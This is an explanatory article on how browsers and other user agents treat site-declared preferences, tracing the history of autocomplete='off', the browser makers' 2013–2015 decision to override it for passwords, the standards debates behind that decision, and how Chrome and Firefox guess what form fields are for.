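# When browsers, assistive software and AI agents override what a website asks for

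## What user agents are and how strongly a site's declarations bind them

Web developers can attach machine-readable requests to their sites. For example, the HTML attribute `autocomplete="off"` asks a browser not to remember what a visitor types into a form field. Banks often put it on the fields for the account number and PIN. According to MDN's web developer guide *How to turn off form autocompletion*, many current browsers offer to save the login anyway and, if the visitor agrees, fill it in on the next visit.

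The attribute is a site-declared preference, meaning a statement of how a site's owner wants software to handle its pages, forms or content. Software is technically free to ignore such a statement. Site owners also ask browsers not to let readers zoom and AI companies not to train models on their text. Browsers, and the assistive software that disabled people use, have long disregarded some of these preferences and always obeyed others. The makers of AI agents (systems built on an AI model that read websites and click, type or buy on a person's instructions) now face the same choice. How useful the older practice is as a guide for them depends on what a browser is supposed to be and how binding each kind of declaration is to begin with.

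### What counts as a user agent

Web engineers call a browser a *user agent*. The most detailed account of the term comes from the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which works on the web's overall architecture within the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The TAG published a first draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), in November 2025. It published a revised draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), on 24 August 2026 and the finished note, W3C's *User Agents* (2026), on 22 October.

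A user agent is any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, whether it only displays pages or also performs actions the user has requested or authorised. This definition barely changed between August and October. Browsers are the most common example, but the TAG also counts search engines, voice assistants, and generative AI systems that summarise pages, help people navigate them or act on them automatically. An AI agent that books a train ticket for someone is therefore a user agent in the same sense as Firefox.

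Whether a program counts as a user agent depends mostly on whether it acts "on behalf of its user." A program that gathers pages to train a company's own model has no user in this sense, even if its requests look the same to the server. Search engines are harder to classify. The TAG lists them without distinguishing the results page, which serves a person searching, from the crawler that collected the pages beforehand.

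One product can be a user agent in some parts and not in others. A shop's app acts for the shop while it shows the shop's own pages. If it also opens outside sites, the part that opens them has a user agent's duties. If the app makes the shop's pages hard to tell from outside ones, for instance by showing no address bar or other sign of where a page comes from, the TAG expects it to meet those duties for the shop's pages as well.

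The TAG lists three duties: protection, honesty and loyalty. Protection means that merely visiting a page does not let it install software or access hardware, and that the user agent limits how far sites can track a person. How much it must limit tracking depends on what is feasible. A browser fails in this duty if it sends the same identifying cookie to content embedded on unrelated sites, because it could avoid doing so, but not if it reveals a stable IP address, which it currently cannot avoid.

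Honesty means explaining what is happening in a form the user can follow, including anything the software does automatically. The October note adds that when a user agent transforms content or takes actions the user cannot readily observe, it gives the user a view of its sources, its actions and their outcomes. This addition fits AI systems closely.

Loyalty bears most directly on site-declared preferences. A user agent puts its user's interests above those of the company that makes it and of any other party, including a website. But the TAG does not treat every restriction that a site imposes as disloyal. A user agent may help its user make what the W3C note calls a credible commitment, meaning a restriction on the user's later options that a site demands before it provides a service. The note's example is Encrypted Media Extensions, the copy-protection system in browsers. Around 2012, browser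 makers feared that film and music companies would keep their work off the web unless browsers made copying difficult, so they struck a bargain under which browsers now enforce copying restrictions on anyone who plays protected media. The TAG calls this an imperfect case and acknowledges that many people think the bargain was a mistake. In its view, a bad bargain breaches loyalty only if the browser makers were not putting users first when they made it.

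None of this is binding. W3C and its member organisations have endorsed neither the August draft nor the October note, and the TAG expects the duties to take effect through the standards that user agents implement. The October note also changed the August draft's statement that a user agent "must serve its user's interests" to say that it "serves" them, and removed most of the other "musts" and "shoulds".

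W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025), a related document, does have the members' endorsement. It states that a user agent acting for a person "always puts that person's interest first", with duties that include protection, discretion and honesty. It covers personal data, so the endorsement does not obviously extend to zooming or form-filling. It also distinguishes a person's interest from what the person wants at the moment, since a user agent should make it difficult to connect to a site whose authenticity it cannot verify, even when the user is trying to do so.

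### The user-first principle and RFC 8890

Two older ideas lie behind these duties. The first is an ordering of interests that web engineers call the priority of constituencies. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (February 2026) puts users' needs first, followed by those of page authors, browser makers and specification writers, with theoretical purity last. It adds that the ordering "isn't absolute", because features that are hard for authors to use reduce the amount of good content that reaches users, and because browser makers have a limited number of engineers.

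*The Priority of Constituencies Needs a Rewrite* (Notarte, 2023) quotes an earlier wording from W3C's HTML Design Principles, under which designers should weigh a burden on users more heavily than the same burden on authors, so a heavy burden on authors could still outweigh a trivial one on users. The current headline, "always put user needs above all", leaves less room for that, although the caveat beneath it restores some. W3C has also adopted the ordering in its statement of purpose, which places users' needs above those of W3C members.

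The principle is meant for people who design web features. It applies to how strongly a specification should word the instruction attached to `autocomplete="off"`, and only indirectly to what a browser may do with the attribute once the specification exists.

The second idea comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols and publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), by Mark Nottingham, was published in August 2020. It sets out the view of the Internet Architecture Board, a senior body alongside the IETF, that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties.

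Nottingham defines end users as the people whose activities the standards support, whether they are "at the keyboard" or represented by software. The example given is a daemon, a program that runs in the background, but the definition also covers a person who sends an AI agent to a website. The same person may be a buyer one day and a publisher the next, so someone who runs a personal blog and does not want machines copying it is an end user too. When two end users have reasonable but conflicting wishes, Nottingham advises minimising the harm, which is much less decisive than a rule that favours the user over the site.

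The memo also argues that without a browser, a person would have to run a program from each service and trust it with everything on the computer. The browser stands between the person and the site, and gives the site limited access inside a sandbox. Since several browsers implement the same standards, people can switch, which gives browser makers a reason to consider what users need. Nottingham concedes that the small number of browsers represents a very diverse public imperfectly.

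RFC 8890 is informational, so it is not an IETF standard and cannot become one. It leaves each working group to decide what counts as a "negative impact on end users", and warns that merely asserting a harm is not enough. It also gives the user-first principle little independent support, because its acknowledgements name the HTML5 version of the priority of constituencies as an influence.

### A scale of declarations

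Site owners' requests differ in what happens when software ignores them. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of declaration | Example | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | `autocomplete="email"` on a form field | Convenience: a browser that disregards it fills in the form less accurately |
| Request about behaviour | `autocomplete="off"` on a form field | A "should not" in the HTML Standard |
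| Request to stay away | A line in robots.txt, the file in which a site asks automated visitors to keep out of some or all of its pages | Convention: the server may still deliver the page to a visitor that ignores the file |
| Preference about later use | A statement that a page is not for AI training, of the kind that the IETF's AIPREF working group is drafting a standard for | The good faith of whoever already holds a copy |
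| Contract term | A clause in the terms of service that forbids automated purchases | Contract law, where the terms bind the person or company concerned |
| Access control | A login | The server, which withholds the page |

The first four rows are site-declared preferences, while the last two are contract terms and access controls. A contract term binds a person or a company, but nothing technical stops software from breaking it. An access control works whether or not the visitor cooperates, so a visitor who doesn't cooperate would have to break in. The ranking by force is approximate, because a contract term that a court will enforce may matter more to a company than a weak technical barrier.

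One web page can carry several of these at once. A bank's login page may have `autocomplete="off"` on the PIN field, terms of service that forbid customers to share the PIN, and the login itself. A browser that fills in the PIN disregards the attribute but does not bypass the login, because it still submits the correct PIN for the server to check.

A single attribute can express either a hint or a request. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, the part of the HTML Standard that deals with forms, describes `autocomplete` as a way to "hint" how a browser should help with filling in a field, "or indeed whether to" help at all. A site that uses `autocomplete="email"` is describing the field and leaving the browser to work out how to help. If it uses `autocomplete="off"`, it is asking the browser not to help, and the word "hint" makes that request sound weaker than the rest of the text allows.

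### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Most internet standards use a shared set of keywords to show how strongly each requirement binds, as defined in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification, MUST NOT an absolute prohibition, and MAY something truly optional. SHOULD is weaker than MUST because "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item", but anyone who ignores it must first understand the full implications and weigh them carefully. SHOULD NOT discourages behaviour that is sometimes acceptable or even useful, and the same care is required before going against it.

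*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) settled for the IETF that key words such as "should not" have their special meanings only when capitalised. WHATWG, which maintains the HTML Standard, gives the lowercase words the same meanings as the capitals. Its *Infra* standard, which sets conventions for its other standards, describes this as a "willful violation" of the IETF rule, made for legibility. A lowercase "should not" in the HTML Standard therefore has the full force of SHOULD NOT.

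The rules for autofill use all three levels. A browser *must* fill in only values that the user could have entered. If a menu offers Steve, Rebecca, Jay and Bob, and the browser has stored only the name Evan, it has to leave the menu unchanged. When a field carries `autocomplete="off"`, the browser *should not* remember what the user types there or offer earlier values. WHATWG's example is a bank's account and PIN fields. A browser *may* let the user change "off" to "on", "despite the page author's objections".

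Under the same passage, browsers may also consider relabelling a text field that comes just before a password field as "username", and the password field as "current-password", even where the site has marked both "off". The bank's form fits this description exactly. WHATWG introduces this permission with "more specifically", as though it were an instance of letting the user override the site, but the rule doesn't require the user to do anything. A browser maker can read it as permission to relabel the fields by default.

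People who work on the standard have argued over whether SHOULD was the right level. O'Connor (2013), in *Both autocomplete="on" and autocomplete="off" are UA hints*, asked the HTML working group to weaken it to MAY, using the example of someone who signs up on a site whose registration form has no `autocomplete` attribute and accepts a unique password generated by the browser. When they return to log in, the login form has `autocomplete="off"`. A browser that follows the standard will not fill in the stored password, and the person cannot type it because they have never known it.

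Robin Berjon, another participant, replied that this was exactly the kind of good reason a SHOULD allows for, so the wording already covered it. In April 2014 O'Connor, now acting as editor, closed the request without a change and wrote that he agreed.

The browser in that story may fill in the password under either wording. Its maker needs no reason to do so under a MAY, but under a SHOULD NOT it needs a valid one and must have thought through the consequences. Bradner doesn't require anyone to publish that reasoning, and appoints nobody to judge it. Weighing the consequences is also harder because `autocomplete="off"` doesn't show why the site set it. According to WHATWG, it can indicate that the data is particularly sensitive, that nobody will use the value again (as with a one-time bank key), or that the site wants to use its own system of suggestions instead of the browser's.

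### Override, repair, non-support and user setting

Developers tend to say that software "ignores" a site when it does something other than what the site's markup seems to call for. The word can refer to four different situations.

An *override* occurs when software recognises a site's declared preference but does something else. For example, a browser overrides the preference when it recognises `autocomplete="off"` on a login form but still offers to save the password.

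*Repair* is what software does with faulty markup. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2025) recommends that formats limit the damage from errors, and gives the example of CSS, the language for styling pages, in which a typo in one property makes the browser drop that property and keep the rest. Repair can produce the opposite of what an author meant. Suppose a developer writes `autocomplete="none"`, expecting it to work like "off". The browser doesn't recognize "none", so it uses a default, which is "off" if the surrounding form is set to "off" and "on" otherwise. So the browser may well remember the data. It has followed the standard, and there was no valid preference for it to override.

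*Non-support* means that the software has no working implementation of a feature. W3C advises designers to make new features detectable, so that a page can find out when one is missing and use an alternative. The page gets no such signal when the software supports a feature but overrides the page's setting. Under the HTML Standard, for example, a user or browser that overrides `autocomplete="off"` changes an internal label on the field, so a script on the page that reads the attribute still gets "off".

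Finally, the software may be following the user's *explicit setting*. People often call this an override too, and the site's preference is set aside, but the user made the decision and the software carried it out. A setting can also be stricter than the site's preference. WHATWG lets browsers offer users an "always off" setting, which stops the browser from ever remembering a value, even when the site allows it.

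Developer references blur the difference between not supporting a feature and deliberately ignoring it. MDN describes browsers that save logins despite `autocomplete="off"` as ones that "do not support" the setting for login fields. The Can I use compatibility table *autocomplete attribute* lists most browsers as supporting the attribute but notes that many intentionally ignore "off" on certain fields. When a developer on the WHATWG mailing list complained that Chrome was about to ignore hints, Maynard (2014) answered that it was "just removing a bad feature".

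Four questions, taken in order, separate the cases:

1. Is the declaration valid? If the markup is malformed or the value unknown, the software is repairing it.
2. Does the software act on this declaration anywhere? If it never does, it does not support the feature.
3. Did the user choose this outcome, through a setting or by answering a prompt? If so, the software is following the user.
4. If the declaration is valid, the software does act on it elsewhere, and the user has chosen nothing, the software is overriding it.

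The fourth question settles the Chrome dispute. Evan Stade, the Chrome engineer who announced the change, wrote that Chrome would ignore "off" for stored data such as addresses but still respect it for earlier entries such as past searches. Chrome could read the attribute and still acted on it in some places, so this was an override and Maynard's description was wrong. If Chrome had dropped the attribute altogether, the change would have counted as non-support, though the motive and the effect on a checkout form could have been identical. The test therefore classifies the mechanism without establishing whether the browser maker had a good reason.

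The test applies twice to the bank login. The browser's offer to save the PIN is an override, because nobody asked for it and a default that the user has never touched is not an explicit setting. If the user then clicks "save", the browser is following the user's choice when it fills in the PIN a week later.

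## Why browsers stopped obeying autocomplete="off" for passwords

For more than a decade, browsers did not offer to save the password if a bank's login form carried `autocomplete="off"`. Banks had made this a condition of allowing a browser on their sites. Between late 2013 and 2015, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla all stopped obeying the attribute for passwords, arguing that it made people less safe.

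### How the banks got their way

Microsoft introduced the autocomplete attribute with Internet Explorer 5 in 1999, according to Mozilla's *The autocomplete attribute and web documents using XHTML*. Mozilla, the open-source project behind Netscape 6 and later Firefox, adopted it under pressure from banks. In late 2000 Eric Pollmann, in *Server can't turn off Password Manager*, complained that Wells Fargo was blocking Netscape 6 users from their accounts. The bank had replied that the browser stored passwords on the hard drive, so anyone else using the computer could log on. A support engineer added that Citibank would also drop Netscape 6 unless the bank could disable the password manager on its site.

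Steve Morse, the developer assigned to the problem, thought the decision belonged to the user and asked "whose browser is it anyway". He suggested letting sites opt out of the password manager, with a preference that let users overrule them. Citibank rejected this compromise. Morse reluctantly made the browser obey autocomplete="off" without the preference, so that nobody could turn off the protection on a machine in an internet café. This meant that anyone who wanted to save every password would have to compile their own browser.

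A former member of Wells Fargo's web banking group said in the same discussion that the bank considered customers responsible for passwords they left on a slip of paper on the desk. But if the browser stored a password and someone stole money, the bank feared the bad press could force it out of web banking. A developer later wrote in another Mozilla bug report that several institutions had "essentially forced" the change.

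WHATWG began writing the attribute into a draft standard in 2004, and people on its mailing list argued over whether banks needed it. Rowe (2004) said that banks had blocked old versions of Mozilla that didn't support it, and would probably block newer ones if anyone publicised a hidden setting to ignore it. Ley (2004) replied that banks allowed Internet Explorer, even though its users could remove the attribute with a script saved as a bookmark. Both could be right if banks cared mainly about what ordinary customers would do by accident.

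The draft's editor, Ian Hickson (2004), at first accepted Rowe's wording, which allowed browsers to let users disable the attribute but said they had to support it by default and should not make the switch trivially easy to reach. Lachlan Hunt objected the following March that a bank had no right to enforce its policies in someone else's browser. Hickson answered in *Objection to autocomplete Attribute* (2005) that "banks blackmail vendors into supporting this feature" and that WHATWG could do little about it. Three days later, after another participant asked why the specification should help the blackmailers, Hickson nevertheless weakened the support requirement to a SHOULD. He explained that a SHOULD left room for exceptions, "such as the user saying otherwise".

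The warning against letting users easily override the attribute lasted longer. WHATWG's *Autocomplete Types*, an obsolete proposal from around 2011, reproduces a passage telling browsers not to let users "trivially override" it because of "significant security implications". The current WHATWG text keeps the "should not" but drops the warning, so it no longer discourages browser makers from giving users an easy way to overrule the site.

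In *Objection to autocomplete Attribute*, Matthew Thomas (2005) predicted that Microsoft would have to be the first browser maker to drop the attribute, because most banks could risk blocking any browser except Internet Explorer. If people later spread out over more browsers, he thought, browser makers would have to drop it together. Hickson doubted that even Microsoft could drop it, because a new version of Internet Explorer would have few users at first, so banks would block it and Microsoft would soon "fix" the problem.

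### Internet Explorer 11, Chrome 34, and two versions of Firefox

Microsoft went first with Internet Explorer 11, released in October 2013. It said the browser would ask users whether to save a password even on login forms marked "off", but would still obey the attribute on other fields. Redmond Magazine's *IE 11 Password Handling* (2014) reported that users could turn the prompts off. In January 2014, Microsoft's Adrian Bateman (2014) wrote that the company had heard no significant negative feedback.

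Google followed soon after. In December 2013 its engineers approved a patch, *Ignore autocomplete='off' for usernames and passwords* (jww, 2013), and Joel Weinberger (2013), who wrote it, argued for the change on a W3C mailing list. Chrome at first made the new behaviour optional, but on 11 February 2014 Weinberger announced that it was now the default in Chrome's experimental build. Peter Kasting (2014) welcomed the news. He had found the attribute so "user-hostile" that he once wrote a browser extension to disable it. By April, web developers were complaining about the effects in Chrome 34. The website Can I use dates Chrome's partial support from version 27, but that version came out in the spring of 2013, months before the patch, so the entry must refer to something else or be mistaken.

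Sources also disagree about Firefox. Can I use gives version 30 and makandra's *Chrome 34+, Firefox 38+, IE11+ ignore autocomplete=off* gives version 38. Mozilla's bug reports show that the change came in two steps:

- Firefox 30, from June 2014, began offering to save passwords on forms marked "off". Gavin Sharp, in *ignore autocomplete="off" when offering to save passwords via the password manager*, had proposed this. When the user came back, Firefox left the form empty until they chose their username from a list.
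- Firefox 38, from May 2015, also began filling in those forms as the page loaded. The request came from a user in al_9x, *Ignore autocomplete="off" for filling login forms*.

Each source is therefore right about half of the change.

Sources conflict on whether Safari overrode autocomplete="off" by default. In December 2013, Apple's Maciej Stachowiak (2013) described a setting that let users save passwords against a site's wishes, and said it was off by default. Six months later, a Microsoft manager told Redmond Magazine's readers that Safari also saved passwords on such forms. Users in the Apple forum thread *7.0.2: Autocomplete="off" still busted* complained that Safari 7 and 8 filled in fields marked "off". Apple may have changed the default, or those users may have turned the setting on. David Scheck (2006), a Safari user, had asked for such an override in *User should be able to override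 the autocomplete=off in html*.

### The case for overriding the attribute

Browser makers argue that autocomplete="off" disables password managers, and that people who have to remember their passwords choose weak ones or reuse them. They also argue that users blame the browser when it doesn't save a password, because they can't see the attribute, and that a site doesn't know enough about a person's situation to decide for them whether to save it.

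The claim about password managers was true. According to Sharp, the attribute stopped Firefox from filling in a saved login and from saving a new one. Justin Dolske, another Mozilla developer, noted that users could still pick a saved username from a list to get the password. But if the attribute was already there on a user's first visit, they had no saved username to pick.

When browser makers stopped obeying the attribute for passwords, they withdrew a control they had deliberately given to sites. Morse added the attribute to Mozilla specifically to stop the password manager from working on bank sites, and the HTML Standard illustrates it with a bank's PIN field. Some contributors to Sharp's bug report were therefore wrong to argue that it had never been meant for password managers, only for suggestions of earlier entries.

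It is plausible that blocking password managers may lead people to choose weaker passwords, but nobody in these discussions measured the effect. Weinberger pointed to leaked password databases as evidence that people choose bad passwords. The leaks don't show how many of those people would have chosen better ones if more sites had let their browser save them. Robert Kaiser, a technically skilled Mozilla contributor, described only his own habits. He used a deliberately simple password for the Austrian Federal Railways, whose site blocked the password manager, and complicated ones elsewhere.

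The evidence is better for browsers that generate passwords. According to Stachowiak, Safari suggested a random password only if it could fill it in later, so a site that used "off" also stopped Safari from offering its customers a strong password. O'Connor's case of the person locked out with a password they had never seen also depends on password generation. A browser without a generator makes a strong password practical, but the user still has to think of one and can save "123456" instead.

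Security specialists mostly accepted the argument anyway. In April 2014 Rory McCune revised the advice on this attribute in the testing guide of OWASP, a nonprofit whose recommendations many web developers follow. Johannes Ullrich (2014), in *And the Web it keeps Changing*, published by the SANS Technology Institute, called a password manager the only real way around bad passwords. MDN now describes password management in browsers as "generally seen as a net gain for security", even for users who have not set a master password to encrypt what the browser stores. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but some came from people outside the browser companies.

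Microsoft had direct evidence that users blamed the browser when sites disabled its form suggestions. *Known Issue* (Suh, 2025) quotes an Internet Explorer developer's blog that listed "It doesn't work" among the top complaints about the feature. When the team investigated, it usually found that the site had turned suggestions off. These complaints were about forms in general, but there is little reason to think people would be better at spotting the cause on a login page.

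If users can't see that a site has blocked password saving, the browser could tell them. Safari did this to some extent. Drew Willcoxon, who wrote the Firefox 30 change, noticed that Safari showed a message on password fields marked "off" saying that the site had prevented it from saving the password. When another contributor suggested a similar warning in Firefox's save prompt, Willcoxon at first opposed it as a concession to sites and asked what users should do with the information. Helping users and protecting the browser's reputation were both reasons to ignore "off", so the complaints alone can't show which one motivated Microsoft.

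The last premise, that sites don't know the user's situation, is only partly right. When someone defended "off" as a protection for people on public terminals, Evan Stade answered that only the user can tell whether they are at one. He was right, and this weakens the case for using the attribute because a computer might be shared. Sites also used it inconsistently. One Mozilla contributor complained that Hotmail blocked the password manager for a junk account while Gmail did not, and Stade saw "no particular correlation with risk to the user" in how sites used the attribute.

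A site's developers do know what each field is for. They know, for example, that a box on an administrator's page will hold somebody else's new password, which a browser can only infer. Some of the objections were easy to answer and others weren't, depending on whether they concerned the user's circumstances or the purpose of the field.

Stade also rejected a proposal to ask users what they wanted whenever a form was marked "off", saying that they could not make an informed choice. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the user knows whether the computer is public. The objection is stronger for addresses, which that discussion was about, than for passwords, where all three browser makers relied on a prompt. Weinberger argued that Chrome complied with the letter of the rules because it saved a password only after the user agreed, which was no different from the user copying and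 pasting it.

### Objections from banks, developers and auditors

Stachowiak said large financial and shopping sites had told Apple they feared that customers would save passwords on public computers by mistake. The sites also feared "friendly fraud", in which friends or relatives with a few minutes at someone's machine would use a saved login. Weinberger replied that public computers posed worse dangers, such as programs that record every keystroke, and that Chrome did not try to defend against an attacker with physical access. He also thought there was very little evidence of such attacks, compared with the evidence about weak passwords.

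This reply is more convincing for public computers than for relatives. A nephew who wants to look at his aunt's bank account is unlikely to install a keystroke recorder, but he may well click the login button if the browser has already filled in her password. The lack of evidence is also weaker support than it seems, because victims of this kind of fraud would complain to their bank, not to Google. Stachowiak agreed with most of Weinberger's reasoning, but added in a later message (2013) that Apple did give some thought to local attackers, and that the same counter-arguments had mostly failed to persuade sites.

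Mozilla's developers worried about a different kind of theft, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious script to run inside a trusted site's page. If the browser has already filled in the password, the script can read it. Daniel Veditz, who reviewed the change for security, pointed out that the victim didn't have to visit the site, because an attacker's page could load it in a frame. Chrome therefore waited for a click or keypress before handing the password to the page, and did not fill forms in frames until the user had chosen a username.

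Firefox 30's version of this safeguard was the list of usernames. Brian Smith, another contributor, objected that "off" offered no protection, because an attacker who added a fake login form would leave the attribute out. Sharp accepted this but kept the extra step as a defence against clickjacking, in which a page tricks people into clicking something they can't see. A year later, when a colleague in al_9x's bug report asked why sites should be able to prevent automatic filling, Sharp could not remember the reasons, and Firefox 38 dropped the step.

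The most serious practical complaints came from people who ran account-management pages. Alan Pinstein, a web developer, reported in Kasting's discussion thread that Chrome 34 treated "change password" forms as login forms. It put a username into an unrelated field that the user had left empty on purpose, and filled in only one of the two boxes for the new password, so the site rejected the form. Dan Poltawski of Moodle, a system that schools use to run online courses, said that browsers were filling in optional password fields that users never looked at (quoted in Sharp, 2014). An administrator who edited a pupil's account and clicked "save" could change the pupil's password without noticing.

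Prompts don't help here, since the administrator may have agreed to save the password months earlier on the real login page. The remedy was a new value, `autocomplete="new-password"`, which marks a field as the place to create a password. MDN recommends it for pages where one person sets another's password, but warns that some browsers may not comply. Firefox was slow to adopt it, and Mozilla's bug report on the value stayed open for about four years. One commenter complained that it would give sites back the control Mozilla had just taken away. It does to some extent, but a site that uses the value has to describe what the field is for, which lets the browser offer a generated password.

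Other developers used password fields for things that are not passwords, because these fields show dots instead of text. A developer who signed as JC gave the examples of social security numbers and credentials for connecting business systems, and said that an offer to save them would confuse users. Mozilla's contributors replied that users could decline the offer and that developers were misusing the field. JC answered that HTML had no other field that hid its contents, so developers had used the closest thing available.

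Sharp later conceded that such cases existed, but thought they were rare and saw no reliable way for a browser to tell good uses of the attribute from bad ones. Dolske proposed "recipes", exceptions that Mozilla would write for particular sites where Firefox should still obey "off", and the developer of the Firefox 38 change kept the relevant code for that purpose. JC's other worry, about credit card numbers in ordinary text fields, was mistaken, because Firefox still obeyed "off" in those fields and its form history already left out anything that passed the arithmetic check built into standard card numbers.

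Some sites told Apple that consumer finance rules required them to use autocomplete="off". Ullrich advised developers to keep the attribute to pass audits under PCI, the payment card industry's security standard, even though browsers had stopped obeying it: "you are not defending against hackers but against auditors". When asked for a reference, Ullrich cited the standard's ban on storing certain card data but doubted that it covered passwords. Because an audit examines the shop's website and not the customer's browser, a site could pass by including an attribute that had no effect. A developer who wants to satisfy an auditor will put "off" on everything, which helps to explain why it had become such a poor guide to risk.

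For years, fear of retaliation had held browser makers back more than any of these arguments. Stachowiak reported that sites had explicitly threatened to block browsers that ignored "off", and might instead build their own password boxes that no browser would recognise. Some sites did try to defeat password managers. Veditz had seen them split the username and password into separate forms, and more workarounds followed. The threat to block browsers had faded because, with so many browsers and phones in use, no bank could plausibly tell customers to use Internet Explorer. This variety weakened the banks more than it divided the browser makers, three of whom changed course within about nine months without any formal agreement. Thomas had expected a more varied market to make the attribute harder to remove.

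### One login form in different browsers

Suppose a bank's login form has one field for the account number and one for the PIN, both marked autocomplete="off". A customer logs in, accepts any offer to save the details, and returns a week later.

| Browser | Offers to save? | What happens a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 29 | No | Both fields are empty |
| Safari, late 2013, default settings | No | Both fields are empty |
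| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | The browser fills both fields |
| Chrome 34 | Yes | The browser gives the page both values after a click or keypress |
| Firefox 30 | Yes | The browser fills the PIN once the customer picks the account number from a list |
| Firefox 38 | Yes | The browser fills both fields as the page loads |

Autocomplete="off" still has one effect even where the password manager ignores it. Browsers normally remember what someone typed in a form if they submit it and then click the Back button. According to MDN, "off" prevents this, so the next person at the computer cannot go back a page and see an account number, for example.

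By early 2019 the differences had narrowed for ordinary login forms but not for unusual ones. The next table gives test results for five browsers with a saved login. The first three rows cover forms with a username and a password, and the rest cover forms with only password fields.

| Form | Firefox 67 | Chrome 72 | Edge 42 | Internet Explorer 11 | Safari 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form marked "off" | Both filled | Both filled | Both filled | Both filled | None |
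| Password marked "off" | Both filled | Both filled | Both filled | Both filled | None |
| Username marked "off" | Both filled | Both filled | Both filled | Both filled | None |
| One password field, "off" | First filled | None | First filled | First filled | None |
| One password field, no attribute | First filled | None | None | First filled | None |
| Two password fields, "off" | First filled | None | None | Second filled | None |
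| Two password fields, no attribute | First filled | None | None | Second filled | None |
| Three password fields, "off" | First filled | None | None | None | None |
| Three password fields, no attribute | First filled | None | None | None | None |

On the ordinary forms, four of the five browsers filled in everything, no matter where the site had put the attribute. Internet Explorer 11 even filled in usernames marked "off", although Microsoft had said it would keep obeying the attribute for usernames. Safari left the fields empty, but it did the same with fields that lacked the attribute, so it may have been waiting for the user to do something.

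On the forms with only password fields, the attribute made a difference in one case, where it had the opposite of its intended effect. Edge filled a lone password field marked "off" but left an unmarked one empty. Otherwise, the result depended on the browser and the number of fields. A form with two or three password fields is usually for changing a password, and Firefox put the old password in the first field every time. This is correct if the form asks for the current password first, but not if it asks only for the new password twice.

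Many browsers still saved and filled in logins despite "off" in July 2026, according to MDN's guide. Some phone browsers may be exceptions. Can I use listed Safari on iOS and Chrome for Android as fully supporting the attribute in April 2024, though its Chrome dates are a reason for caution. Firefox users who agree with the banks can change a setting to make the browser respect "off" again when it fills in logins. Mozilla's *Test login autofill autocomplete when signon.autofillForms.autocompleteOff is false*, a test file from 2024, covers this setting.

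## How browsers guess what a form field is for, and how sites respond

A browser that ignores `autocomplete="off"` still has to decide what to put in the field. HTML doesn't require a site to state what a text box is for, so a box for a postcode and a box for a username may differ only in the words next to them. Browsers guess from those words and other clues. Many of the complaints about browsers ignoring the attribute were about bad guesses. One web developer told Google's engineers to fix autofill before they considered dropping support for "off".

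### What the browser looks at

Firefox examines a form when the user clicks into one of its fields. According to Mozilla's *Form Autofill*, the `autocomplete` value is the clue most likely to be right, if the site has supplied one. For address fields, Firefox relies mostly on a long list of regular expressions, which are patterns that match groups of related words. It compares them with each field's id, name, label and placeholder (the grey example text inside an empty box), then checks the result against the neighbouring fields. For example, several address lines in a row probably hold the street, the flat number and the building.

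Firefox also uses Fathom, a simple machine-learning system, to recognise fields for the name and number on a payment card. Mozilla wanted it because it was more accurate than the older rules. But the model had no samples from Germany or France, so Mozilla waited until Firefox 102 to switch it on for card numbers, according to Mozilla's *Enable using Fathom to recognize credit card number field*.

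Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is built on, uses similar patterns in many languages. One entry in the file that lists them, Chromium (2013), covers "province", "region" and "other", the Spanish "provincia" and the Portuguese "bairro". According to Chromium's *Autofill*, a guide for the project's programmers, the patterns normally count only if the form has at least three fields and they identify at least three different kinds of data. A box labelled "name" on its own could be for the name of a person, a pet or a file, but one followed by boxes for a street and a postcode is almost certainly part of an address. Email addresses and card security codes are among the exceptions to this rule.

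Patterns can also match the wrong fields. The Chromium patch *Use autofill heuristic negative patterns for all attributes* gives the example of a field with the id "nickname" and the label "name". The negative pattern "nick" stopped Chrome from treating the id as a sign of a name field, but the label still matched, so Chrome could suggest the user's real name. The patch added an option that makes one negative match rule out the whole field.

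Chrome also pools evidence from many users. When someone submits a form, the browser can send Google's server a vote on what kind of data each field held. Chrome identifies the form by a 64-bit number computed from its web address and field names, and each field by a 32-bit number computed from its name and type, so that the server can match votes from different people. Later visitors' browsers use these numbers to look up the likely type of each field. Chrome normally gives the pooled votes priority over the patterns.

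Recent versions of Chrome add machine learning that runs on the user's device. According to Chromium (2023), the field classifier can read each field's label, placeholder, `autocomplete` value, id, name and type, plus details of the form such as its button text. The software can split a name like "billingCity" into words before converting them to numbers for the model. Google can set a minimum confidence for each answer, or have the model give no answers for a form if its confidence is too low for one field. Chrome then falls back on the patterns. Google says Chrome 134 added a separate model for password forms.

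The guesses now involve more sensitive data. *Chrome now helps you fill in passport, driver’s license, vehicle information and more* (Jersch, 2025) announced an "enhanced autofill" that can enter passport and driving licence numbers. *Chrome is bringing advanced autofill capabilities to your phone with Google Wallet* (Lim and Jersch) later announced that it was coming to phones. The feature is optional, according to Google's *Fill out forms automatically in Chrome*, and Chrome asks for confirmation before it fills anything in. But the better guesses come with some loss of privacy, because Storyboard18's *Google Chrome now supports autofill for licences, passports and vehicle details* reported that the feature has to send Google the page's address and snippets of its content.

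### When the guess contradicts the site

According to Chromium's guide, when these methods disagree with the site, the `autocomplete` attribute overrides both the patterns and the pooled votes, "except for off". The source code is more complicated. The table combines the guide with the rules in Chromium (2013), a file that Google's engineers were still revising in late 2025.

| The site declares | Chrome's other evidence suggests | Chrome's conclusion |
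|---|---|---|
| `postal-code` | A city | Postcode |
| `address-line2` | A flat number | Flat number |
| `tel` | A particular format of phone number, according to pooled votes | The format in the votes |
| `off` | A city | City |
| An invented value, such as `new-user-street-address` | A street | Street, but Chrome offers no suggestions by default |
| An invented value | A card number | Card number, with suggestions as usual |

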